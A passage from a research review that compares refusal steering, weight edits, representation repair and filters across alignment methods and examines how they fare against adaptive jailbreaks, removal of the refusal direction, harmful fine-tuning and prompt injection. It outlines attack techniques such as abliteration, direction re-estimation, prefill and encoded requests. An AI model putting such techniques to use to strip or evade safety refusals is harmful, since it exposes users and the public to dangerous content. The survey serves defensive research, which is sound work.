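Nguyen and colleagues ran the closest controlled test. They aligned the same base models with three different methods, then steered each resulting model towards refusal. In the two model families where they measured the effect on attacks, steering helped after every method, but by very different amounts. One method produced the Gemma model that was easiest to steer, but a Qwen model that was almost impossible to steer. Other studies compare models with different training recipes, but most of those models also differ in size, data or pretraining.

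### Three alignment methods from the same base models

Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separately with SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO, which gave nine aligned models. In reasoning SFT, the example answers begin with reasoning about whether the request is harmful. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO also needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so they built 11,179 preference pairs for it from BeaverTails.

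Before any steering, the ORPO models resisted jailbreaks best in every family. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against them 3.4% to 21.8% of the time, compared with 35.3% to 47.8% for the SFT models. Reasoning SFT was only slightly better than SFT against these attacks in Llama and Gemma, and no better in Qwen, but it caused far less over-refusal. Gemma refused 0.8% of harmless XSTest prompts after reasoning SFT, compared with 36.0% after SFT.

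The researchers then computed a refusal direction for each model by difference in means. Each method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In all three families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72. Recomputing a single Gemma model's direction from resampled prompts gave cosine similarities above 0.9, so the choice of prompts does not fully explain the differences between methods.

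The first token of the training answers may help explain why reasoning SFT differs from the other methods. In Gemma and Qwen, it taught the model to begin every answer with a marker that opens its reasoning, whether or not the request was harmful. Labunets traces the refusal direction to training answers that all start with the same refusal word, and with reasoning SFT that word no longer comes first. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it fits Llama less well because the reasoning version of Llama often refused plain harmful requests without writing any reasoning.

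The components that most affected refusal also differed by alignment method. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After reasoning SFT, it was the MLP in layer 31, which supported refusal. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three methods. A weight edit that first searches for the components to change, as Steer2Edit does, could adapt to these differences. An edit that always changes attention heads might work after one method and fail after another.

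### How steering worked after each method

Nguyen and colleagues steered each model with its own refusal direction, so they tested an intervention refitted to each model. They tried two sets of five layers. In the first set, which they call recognition layers, activations for harmful and harmless requests differ most relative to the size of the activations. The second set, the execution layers, has the largest causal effect on refusal.

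To measure the causal effect of a layer, they ran the model on a harmful prompt and replaced that layer's activation with the one from a harmless prompt. Let *L* be the score of the most probable refusal token minus the score of the most probable compliance token. The effect of the layer is

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

If *L* is 4 for the harmful prompt, −4 for the harmless one and 2 after the replacement, then Δ = (2 − 4)/(−4 − 4) = 0.25. The replacement moved the model a quarter of the way from refusal to compliance.

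Steering the recognition layers usually worked better than steering the execution layers. The table shows the results for the recognition layers at the highest strength tested, α = 20, on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and 200 MMLU questions. In the Qwen model with reasoning SFT, the recognition and execution layers were the same.

| Model | Alignment method | Successful attacks | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
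| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | reasoning SFT | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning SFT | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

In Gemma, steering stopped about half of the attacks that had succeeded after reasoning SFT but less than a fifth of those that had succeeded after SFT. In Qwen, it stopped hardly any after reasoning SFT but more than four fifths after SFT. The alignment method alone therefore does not predict how well steering will work.

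The choice of layers may explain part of the reversal. After reasoning SFT, the researchers steered Gemma in the middle of the network (layers 22 to 26 of 42) but steered Qwen near the end (layers 31 to 35 of 36), where few layers remain to process the change. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that Gemma's written reasoning amplifies the effect of steering, because the steered model first writes that the request is harmful, and that text then influences the rest of its output.

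Some of the damage in the table was avoidable. At half the strength, steering still reduced the attack success rate on the Qwen SFT model from 32.8% to 15.6% without lowering MMLU accuracy. Steering the ORPO version of Qwen at its execution layers reduced the attack success rate from 18.8% to 8.4% and left accuracy at about 57%. A defender who refits only the vector and copies the layers and strength from another model would miss these settings.

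Steering Llama at α = 10 caused the same failure with every alignment method. MMLU accuracy, already low at 28.5% to 35.5% without steering, fell to 0% in the SFT and ORPO models and 4% in the reasoning SFT model. Guessing would give about 25%, so the steered models had mostly stopped producing usable answers. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to an overlap between safety and general ability in Llama's activations.

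A simpler possibility is that the added vector was too large for Llama. The same vector has a larger effect when the activations are small. A vector of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20 but only a fiftieth as long as one of length 500. The best strength varied widely between models in *PatchBench*, so comparing families at the same values of α is not fair. This is less of a problem for comparisons within Llama, where accuracy at α = 5 was 24.5% after reasoning SFT, 16.5% after SFT and 11.5% after ORPO.

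### Steering away from refusal

Few attacks succeeded against the ORPO version of Gemma, so making it refuse more could hardly help. Nguyen and colleagues instead reversed the intervention to make it refuse less, because its weakness was refusing harmless prompts. At α = −20, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the attack success rate rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% and MMLU accuracy did not change.

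The same reversal had a larger downside in the SFT version of Qwen, where over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0% but successful attacks rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. Steering along a refusal direction can thus correct either kind of error, but the trade-off depends on the model. The researchers did not report XSTest results for steering *towards* refusal, so it is unclear how much over-refusal this caused in any of the nine models. That is a serious omission, since over-refusal is the usual side effect of plain steering.

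Steering a single attention head did not help after any of the alignment methods tested. In the SFT version of Gemma, attack success barely changed, and in the ORPO version, steering away from refusal slightly increased over-refusal. The SFT version of Llama repeated the user's question even at a steering strength of zero, which should have had no effect. The steering software itself had therefore disturbed the model, so we can learn little about steering heads from the Llama result.

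The same problem affects the other comparisons to a lesser degree. At zero strength, attack success against the SFT version of Gemma was 43.2% in the set-up for steering whole layers and 36.0% in the set-up for steering one head. This 7.2-point difference is nearly as large as the 8-point gain from steering that model. The gain is probably still real, because attack success fell steadily as the strength increased, but its size is uncertain. Each result also comes from a single run. When the researchers ran the ORPO version of Gemma twice with the same settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

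ORPO used different training data from both kinds of SFT, so its results may reflect the data as well as the loss. The study also left out DPO and RLHF, the two preference methods developers have used most widely. Nguyen and colleagues excluded online methods such as PPO because they generate new data during training, which would have made matching the data impossible.

### Two finished models from one base

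In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) include more complete training recipes in their comparison. They steered Tülu-3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two finished models that different organisations trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base. For each model, they computed refusal directions from seven safety datasets, using 128 requests that should be refused and 128 that should be answered from each dataset.

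Each direction received a score from 0 to 1 for how often it could change the model's behaviour. The score is the average of the share of harmful prompts on which some strength of the direction made the model comply and the share of harmless prompts on which some strength made it refuse.

| Source of the steering examples | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.990 | 0.960 |
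| HH-RLHF | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, part outside Tülu's training data | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, part inside Tülu's training data | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Every dataset worked on both models, but better on Tülu. Familiarity with the data cannot fully explain this advantage, because four of the datasets were not part of Tülu's supervised training. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. Scores for the same dataset differed by at most 0.14 between models, while scores for the same model differed by almost 0.3 between datasets. The three best datasets were the same for both models. A defender could therefore reasonably choose steering examples on one model and reuse them to compute a new vector for the other.

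The score is a generous measure of a defence, because it lets the vector's strength vary from prompt to prompt and half of it measures how easily the vector *breaks* refusal. A high score means that the vector strongly controls refusal in that model, but not that one fixed strength would stop attacks without blocking harmless requests.

### One repair on Llama, Beaver and Mistral

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, applied one repair to models whose documented recipes include RLHF. They first damaged three models by fine-tuning them on harmful answers and then tried to restore refusal with Self-supervised Representation Defense (SSRD). For each of 50 harmful requests, SSRD records the original model's final-layer activation *e*ᵢᵒ at the last token. It then trains the damaged model to bring its own activation *e*ᵢ back to that value, by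 minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSRD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|e_i - e_i^{\text{o}}\|_1.$$

The bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute differences. If the damaged model's activation is (1, 2) and the original's is (4, 6), the loss is 3 + 4 = 7. SSRD works without example refusals, but it requires the original model and separate training for each damaged model.

The table gives attack success rates on 50 harmful questions asked without a jailbreak. The damaged models were fully fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. The last column gives the rates after ordinary supervised repair with 1,000 requests and safe answers.

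| Model | Documented alignment | Original | Damaged | SSRD | Supervised repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SFT and RLHF | 2% | 86% | 6% | 64% |
| Beaver-7B | RLHF | 40% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SFT | 64% | 96% | 85% | 77% |

SSRD reversed nearly all of the damage in Llama and all of it in Beaver, but only about a third in Mistral. The original Mistral model already answered 64% of the harmful questions, so these results don't establish that the repair works after RLHF but fails after SFT. Gong and colleagues also attribute the failure to Mistral's limited original alignment. That explains why SSRD could not make Mistral safe, but not why the repaired model still answered far more than 64% of the questions.

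DINM supplies its own safe answers and edits a model's weights to produce them in place of harmful ones. It needed only ten examples. In the undamaged models, it reduced attack success from 2% to 0% in Llama, from 40% to 24% in Beaver and from 64% to 8% in Mistral. Average accuracy on three tests of general ability fell by 1.3 to 2.4 points. Mistral, the SFT model, thus gained least from SSRD and most from DINM. The results probably depended on whether the defence relied on the model's existing refusals and how much room the model had to improve, rather than on the alignment method as such.

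Supervised repair also had uneven effects. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 mathematics problems, which raised Llama's attack success rate only from 2% to 10%. Supervised repair then raised it to 61%. It left Beaver at 63% and Mistral at 76%, close to the rates in the table even though the damage had been different. The supervised examples seem to have moved each model towards a level of safety set largely by the repair data, improving badly damaged models but making a well-aligned one much less safe. SSRD returned Llama to 2% and kept most of its gain in mathematics.

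The study cannot isolate the effect of RLHF or SFT, because different organisations made the three models with different data. Its test was also small. A single answer changes a success rate by two percentage points, so Llama's original rate of 2% corresponds to one harmful answer.

### Successive stages and separate starts

Developers usually apply alignment methods one after another, so a defender may want to know whether an intervention still works after the next stage of training. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) examines this for honesty. Its steering method learns small changes to the weights from pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "honest" or "dishonest". A user can then strengthen the change in either direction.

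Clark applied it to checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, whose training splits into two branches. The Instruct branch includes explicit safety data, and the Think branch focuses on reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. The score rises when steering changes answers to moral dilemmas in the intended direction, and falls when it changes them in the wrong direction or affects answers to unrelated questions.

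| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Steering weakened at each stage of the Instruct branch. In the Think branch, it weakened after DPO and recovered in the final model. Clark suggests that safety training adds mechanisms near the output that block attempts to change the model's behaviour, while reasoning training leaves the internal representations easier to control.

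These scores are too low to support much of a conclusion, whereas the same method scored 31.2 on Gemma-3-1B. Repeated runs with different random seeds typically varied by 5 to 7 points, so even the largest change between successive stages in the table, a rise of 5.2 points, could be due to chance. The experiment also concerns honesty, and refusal may behave differently. Labunets found that removing the refusal direction in OLMo-2 had more effect after DPO than after SFT, so later training had made refusal easier to control in that respect.

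Labunets also found that OLMo-2's refusal direction changed little from SFT onwards, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found clearly different directions after different methods. The results may differ because training started from different points. A DPO stage that follows SFT starts with a direction that already produces refusals, so there is little pressure on the model to form a new one. When SFT and ORPO each start from a base model, each has to connect the representation of harm to refusal separately, and the connections can differ. This explanation is an inference from experiments on different models. Training the same base model both ways on the same data would test it.

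Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction from a supervised fine-tuned Tülu model also caused refusals in Meta's separately trained Instruct model. Adding the direction worked much better than removing it. Both results would make sense if the two models' refusal directions were similar but not identical.

Let *u* be the borrowed refusal direction and *v* the model's own, both unit vectors, with cosine similarity *c*. Adding λ*u* moves the activation by λ*c* along *v*. Removing *u* from an activation that lies along *v* leaves 1 − *c*² of its component along *v*. With *c* = 0.75, roughly the similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions in Gemma's later layers, adding the borrowed vector has 75% of the intended effect along *v*, and removing it leaves 44% of the component along *v*.

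A defender only needs to add the vector, and could compensate for the mismatch by adding it at 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 times the strength. However, for each unit of strength, about 0.66 units are perpendicular to *v*, and these may damage the model's answers without making it refuse. Vectors may therefore be reusable between separately aligned versions of one base model, but with more side effects than a refitted vector. Nguyen and colleagues could have tested this on their nine models, but they steered each one only with its own vector.

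### Why success across model families is weak evidence

Many of the defences in earlier studies worked on several model families whose developers had used different alignment methods. For example, the rank-one edit ROSI stopped half of the WildJailbreak attacks that had succeeded against Yi-6B-Chat and 88% of those that had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. Arditi and colleagues classed the Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning and the Llama-3 models as aligned by preference optimisation. At first sight, the edit works after both kinds of alignment, and better after preference optimisation.

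The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, because ROSI should have failed on Yi if it depended on something that only preference training produces. The second half does not follow, because the two models differ in many other ways, including size and pretraining. The same limit applies to Any-Depth Alignment, whose probe was accurate in every model family tested.

Pretraining is the hardest of these differences to rule out, because it can have effects that ordinary tests do not detect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model with one billion parameters. They finished pretraining each copy on a different set of 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism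 of those drafts. All six then went through identical SFT and DPO.

After SFT, the web copy and the safety copy were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The DPO stage, which used preferences for helpful answers, lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy. When the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to safety (finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers), both copies learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

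The order of the pretraining text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. DPO then lowered refusal on AdvBench by 2.6 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the copy trained on it first. Knowing which data and alignment methods went into a model may therefore not be enough to predict how it will respond to more training.

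The effect depends on how large the final window is compared with the rest of pretraining. The difference between the web and safety copies shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the starting checkpoint had already been trained on four trillion tokens. The last 500 million tokens are therefore unlikely to matter much in a modern commercial model. But Llama, Qwen and Gemma models differ in far more than those tokens, so the comparison between families remains uncertain.

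These experiments measured how models respond to further training and did not test a defence. They are most relevant to defences that train the model, such as SSRD and NeST. Two models that initially refuse equally often may respond differently to such a defence, possibly because of differences in their pretraining rather than their alignment.

### In what sense a filter works on any model

An input filter classifies a prompt the same way regardless of which model receives it, so almost by definition it works unchanged on models aligned by different methods. The safety of the whole system still depends on the model.

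If attacks succeed against an unfiltered model at a rate *m*, and a filter catches a share *c* of the successful ones, the remaining success rate is *m*(1 − *c*). A filter with *c* = 0.9 would reduce the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 44.2% to 4.4% for the SFT version of Gemma and from 3.4% to 0.3% for the ORPO version. Both rates would fall by 90%, but the SFT version would still be more than ten times as vulnerable as the ORPO version.

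A filter also cannot undo the model's own over-refusal. If a model refuses a share *o* of harmless requests and the filter wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, the total over-refusal rate is *o* + (1 − *o*)*f*. A filter with *f* = 2% would raise over-refusal on XSTest from 0.8% to 2.8% for the Gemma model with reasoning SFT, and from 31.6% to 33.0% for the one with ORPO. Steering the ORPO model away from refusal could reduce its own over-refusal, which a better filter could not do.

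The calculation for attacks assumes that the filter catches the same share of successful attacks on every model, which is often untrue. Nguyen and colleagues found that role-play attacks succeeded 65% of the time against their SFT version of Llama. Their Qwen models resisted role-play better but were more vulnerable to encoded requests, and 18.3% of requests with the vowels removed succeeded against the ORPO version. These rates are approximate because each type of attack was tested with only 60 prompts. A filter that recognised role-play but missed encoded text would therefore protect Llama better than Qwen.

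Output filters also have to handle differences in how models write. Gong and colleagues tested four filters, which usually recognised more than 90% of harmless texts, but their success with harmful text varied widely. OpenAI's moderation service recognised harmful text from the web well but did much worse on harmful prompts and on harmful answers from language models. A filter tested on one kind of harmful text may therefore do worse on another, including answers from a model with a different style.

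### What a matched test would need

None of these studies applied one defence to SFT, DPO and RLHF versions of the same base model. Janiak and colleagues trained models that would suit such a test, but they compared the alignment methods and did not add a defence to each. They took one SFT version of LLaMA-7B and trained it further with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) is related to DPO but learns from individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs of answers.

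The table shows the share of harmful requests each model accepted. Only the first of the three sets of requests comes from the same source as the safety training data. "Best of 16" means the SFT model wrote 16 answers and the reward model from the PPO training picked one.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| SFT, best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
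| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

Best of 16 is a kind of post-hoc defence, because it selects among the SFT model's answers without changing the model. It helped only a little, probably because a model that accepts nine in ten harmful requests rarely produces a safe answer. When sampling was more random, which made the 16 answers more varied, it reduced acceptance on DataAdvisor from 91.3% to 73.9%. Janiak and colleagues used it only on the SFT model, so the result does not show how it would work after the other methods.

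A matched test with these models would need another supervised version, trained with safety data. The SFT model in the table learned only from ordinary instructions, while the later methods also used safety data, so comparing SFT with DPO would confuse the effect of the method with the effect of the data. The content of the preferences matters just as much. DPO made this LLaMA model much safer, but in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, DPO on preferences for helpfulness made models refuse less.

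The test would also need attacks of suitable difficulty for each model. The PPO model accepted only four of the 1,000 DataAdvisor requests (0.4%), which leaves a defence almost nothing to improve. Stronger jailbreaks, chosen so that each undefended model fails about equally often, would produce enough harmful answers to measure the defence's effect under each alignment method.

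## Do these defences hold when attackers adapt or can change the weights?

A defence that stops every jailbreak on a fixed list can still fail against an attacker who studies it and adapts. What an attacker can try depends on their access to the model. Users of a chat service can only send prompts, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read and change its parameters and run it with any software.

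If attackers can only send prompts, the operator can use any of the defences described so far. An attacker who holds the weights can run the model without its external filters, steering code or checks during generation. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) concludes that a defence for released weights must be built into them. Weight edits such as ROSI meet that condition, but the attacker can edit the weights again.

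An edit also gives no protection if the unedited model is public, because attackers can start from that copy. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, therefore aims such defences at developers who have not yet released their weights. A company that hardens its own copy of a public model protects its own service, but not the original.

Fine-tuning services fall between the two settings, because customers choose the training data but the provider keeps the weights.

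### Planting a false refusal signal

An attacker who has the weights can weaken refusal by removing the refusal direction, often with little loss of general ability. The attacker must first estimate that direction. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) try to make the estimate wrong.

Their method, DDO, rewrites a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. Each one reads the component *a* of its input along the refusal direction and writes along a decoy direction *u*, perpendicular to refusal:

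$$\delta = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u.$$

The settings *s* and β control the strength and sharpness of the response. With both at 1, a harmful prompt with *a* = 4 adds about 15.7 along *u*, while a harmless one with *a* = 1 adds 0.7. The prompts differ by 3 along the refusal direction, but the decoy adds a difference of 15 along *u*. The attacker therefore estimates the direction as (3, 15), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the refusal direction.

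Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on this overlap for an attacker who removes the *k* strongest directions in the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts:

$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\rho_R}{\sigma_k - \rho}.$$

Here σ*_k* is the strength of the *k*-th strongest decoy signal, ρ is the size of everything else in the contrast, and ρ*_R* is the part of ρ that lies along refusal. The bound requires σ*_k* to exceed ρ. In the example, the bound is 3/(15 − 3) = 0.25. Spreading the same total strength over four decoys gives each a strength of 15/√4 = 7.5 and loosens the bound to 0.67. The experiments showed the same trade-off. Going from one group of decoys to four raised the success rate of an attack on one direction from 10% to 27%, but lowered the success rate of an attack on sixteen directions from 5% to 2%.

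The theorem limits the overlap between directions but does not prove that refusal survives. For example, an activation of (3, 15) lies entirely along the attacker's estimated direction, so removing that direction would also remove the refusal component. The choice of decoys therefore matters, and Muhamed and colleagues optimise them against a simulated attack while training the model to keep its refusals and its ordinary answers. On Llama-3-8B, attack success was 72.3% with random perpendicular decoys and 1.8% with optimised ones.

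The table shows results for the six main models with and without DDO. The attacker estimates the refusal direction once, on the model under attack.

| Model | Attack success after refusal removal | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% → 1.8% | 94.8% → 91.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% → 5.0% | 98.0% → 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% → 8.0% | 94.8% → 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% → 0.0% | 80.4% → 83.2% |
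| Mistral-7B | 86.3% → 0.0% | 94.0% → 92.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% → 2.0% | 96.8% → 90.8% |

Attack success also stayed below 10% on seven other models. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on one GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the defences that retrain the model, though finding good settings takes several runs. DDO is refitted for each model, and some of its settings have to differ. For example, overwriting the chosen neurons worked best in Llama but made Gemma's output incoherent, so in Gemma the researchers added the decoy to the neurons' original weights.

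Over-refusal rose in four of the six models. To correct this, Muhamed and colleagues make a separate edit that estimates a second direction from harmless prompts the model wrongly refuses, then removes its influence from the weights. In Llama, the edit raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 91.6% to 99.2%, and attack success fell slightly, to 1.0%.

Stronger attacks succeeded much more often. An automated tool that searches over many weight edits succeeded on 88.7% of harmful requests to the undefended Llama model. With DDO it succeeded on 18%, or 22.3% when the over-refusal correction was added. Against RepBend, a defence that retrains the model, it succeeded on 1.3%. When the attacker re-estimated the direction up to eight times, success reached 65% against a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys. This attack also worked against retraining defences, with success rates as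 high as 58% for RepBend and 75% for Circuit Breakers. The attacked DDO model still scored 5.82 out of 10 for the quality of its ordinary answers, so the attack had not simply made the model unusable.

Truong's method, AMRA, replaces the refusal signal with random stand-ins and adjusts later layers to read them. Llama-3-8B's refusal score was 10.0 before any attack. After an attack, it was 7.8 with AMRA and 5.7 without it. AlphaSteer gave Llama no extra protection in the same test. AMRA's gain was larger in Gemma-2-9B, but the score stayed negative and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong tested only one attack.

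### Hiding the signal and restoring it

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) separates the signal that an attacker measures from the one that the model uses. A "bait" adapter corrupts the residual stream after one layer, and a "recovery" adapter in the next layer repairs it, so later layers receive nearly the original activations. Training the bait lowers the ratio

$$F = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{\text{harmful}} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{\text{harmless}}},$$

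where μ is the mean activation for each set of prompts and tr Σ is its total variance. If the means are 5 apart and the variances add up to 10, *F* is 2.5. Moving the means to within 1 of each other reduces it to 0.1. The recovery objective updates only the recovery adapter, because it would otherwise tend to erase the bait.

The researchers attacked four models with the same automated tool that Muhamed and colleagues used. They recorded the lowest refusal rate among 200 edits, counting only edits that kept KL divergence on harmless prompts below a limit. KL divergence measures how much an edit changes the model's token probabilities, so a higher limit allows more distortion. Each cell gives the refusal rate without the defence and with it.

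| Model | KL at most 0.05 | KL at most 0.10 | KL at most 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97% → 78% | 46% → 78% | 5% → 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% → 67% | 11% → 60% | 8% → 33% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 17% → 84% | 5% → 67% | 2% → 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12% → 82% | 3% → 82% | 0% → 59% |

At the middle limit, which the researchers treat as the main result, the average rose from 16.25% to 71.75%. But at the strictest limit, the defence made Qwen3-4B easier to attack. General knowledge barely changed in any model, but accuracy at following precise instructions fell by 3.9 percentage points in Gemma-3-1B. The researchers did not test for over-refusal.

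The researchers did not compare their method with Circuit Breakers or with two other defences that retrain the model, Representation Noising and Tamper-Resistant Safeguards. They also did not test it against attackers who estimate the refusal direction in other ways. This is a serious gap because re-estimating the direction defeated DDO.

### Further fine-tuning

Neither paper claims that its method withstands further fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues exclude it from the attacks they consider, and *Bait-and-Recover* acknowledges that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo alignment.

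Defences designed to resist fine-tuning have also done badly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, nearly all forms of fine-tuning. It tried 40 settings for each attack on each model and counted only results that kept at least 90% of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

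Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. One of these, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Alignment training had no consistent effect. After an attack, Qwen3 models with alignment training were somewhat less harmful than those without it, while Llama 3 models with the training were somewhat more harmful.

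Some defences worked against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned for this attack, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version tested in this experiment scored at least 0.82.

Russinovich assumes that attackers will remove refusal and trains the model to give plausible but wrong answers once they do. In seven of eight models, 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous requests then contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after an attack. Repeated sampling still recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts tested on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on another model's answers cut its share of flawed answers from 83.4% to 29.5%. The method does not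 protect against prompt jailbreaks, and innocent users of a modified copy could receive false answers stated confidently.

### Why a fixed test set overstates robustness

Attackers who can only send prompts can still learn from each refusal and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed 92% of the time, but a test with one attempt per request would show a 5% success rate. Attackers also choose their method. A defence that stops every attack of four types and none of a fifth blocks 80% on average across the five types, but fails against anyone who uses the fifth.

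Such gaps are common. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared five defences that act while the model runs, on seven models and five types of attack, and found a different weakness in each kind of defence. Steering based on the prompt missed prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer. The paper therefore proposes combining this steering with a probe that reads the model's activations as the answer begins.

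In an adaptive evaluation, attackers know the defence and develop new attacks against the complete defended system, including its filters. The evaluation should allow repeated attempts and report how many were allowed, the worst result and the average. It must also check that the defended model is still useful and that successful attacks produce usable harmful answers. The reward programmes in which people attacked Anthropic's classifiers meet much of this standard, but ROSI's results on WildJailbreak do not because they come from a fixed set of prompts.

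*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that none of 12 published defences held against strong adaptive attackers.

Much of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an assistant reads, such as a web page. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences with low attack success rates on fixed tests had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. This comparison exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the fixed test used 420 cases and the adaptive test used only 40, which were chosen because they were vulnerable.

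*CounterSteer* (2026), a steering defence against prompt injection, fails more often when attackers can try many wordings. In attacks that change a parameter of the assistant's task, single attempts succeeded 30.3% of the time, but a search over 24 wordings succeeded in 13 of 18 cases. The most effective wordings were bland corrections, whereas the researchers had fitted the steering direction to authoritative-sounding commands. The other runtime defences they tested had the same weakness.

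Adaptive attacks can also change which defence looks best. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* trained a separate attacker against each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT, a rival training method, had done better than activation consistency training on fixed tests, but adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% of the time against activation consistency training.

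### A shared mechanism is also a shared target

Arditi and colleagues found a usable refusal direction in all 13 models they studied. A defender can therefore apply a procedure such as ROSI to a new model by computing a new vector, but an attacker can reuse a removal procedure just as easily. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, the standard attack made all six main models answer most harmful requests when no defence was in place.

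Some prompt attacks may exploit the same mechanism. Muhamed and colleagues cite evidence that many jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction without access to the weights. Their results partly fit this. DDO reduced the success rate of GCG, which searches for adversarial text, from 27.7% to 1.7% on Llama-3-8B. But it reduced the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, only from 55.1% to 37.5%.

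Spreading refusal over more directions should make it harder to remove. Training on refusals with varied openings did this in a small model, and Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend resists weight edits because retraining spreads refusal across many parameters. This spreading might hinder a defender who steers towards refusal less than an attacker who tries to remove it, because one direction can still be enough to cause refusal.

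An external filter does not depend on the refusal direction, but putting the same filter in front of all of a provider's models creates a similar risk. A disguise that gets a harmful request past the filter for one model also works for the others, leaving only each model's own refusals to stop the request.
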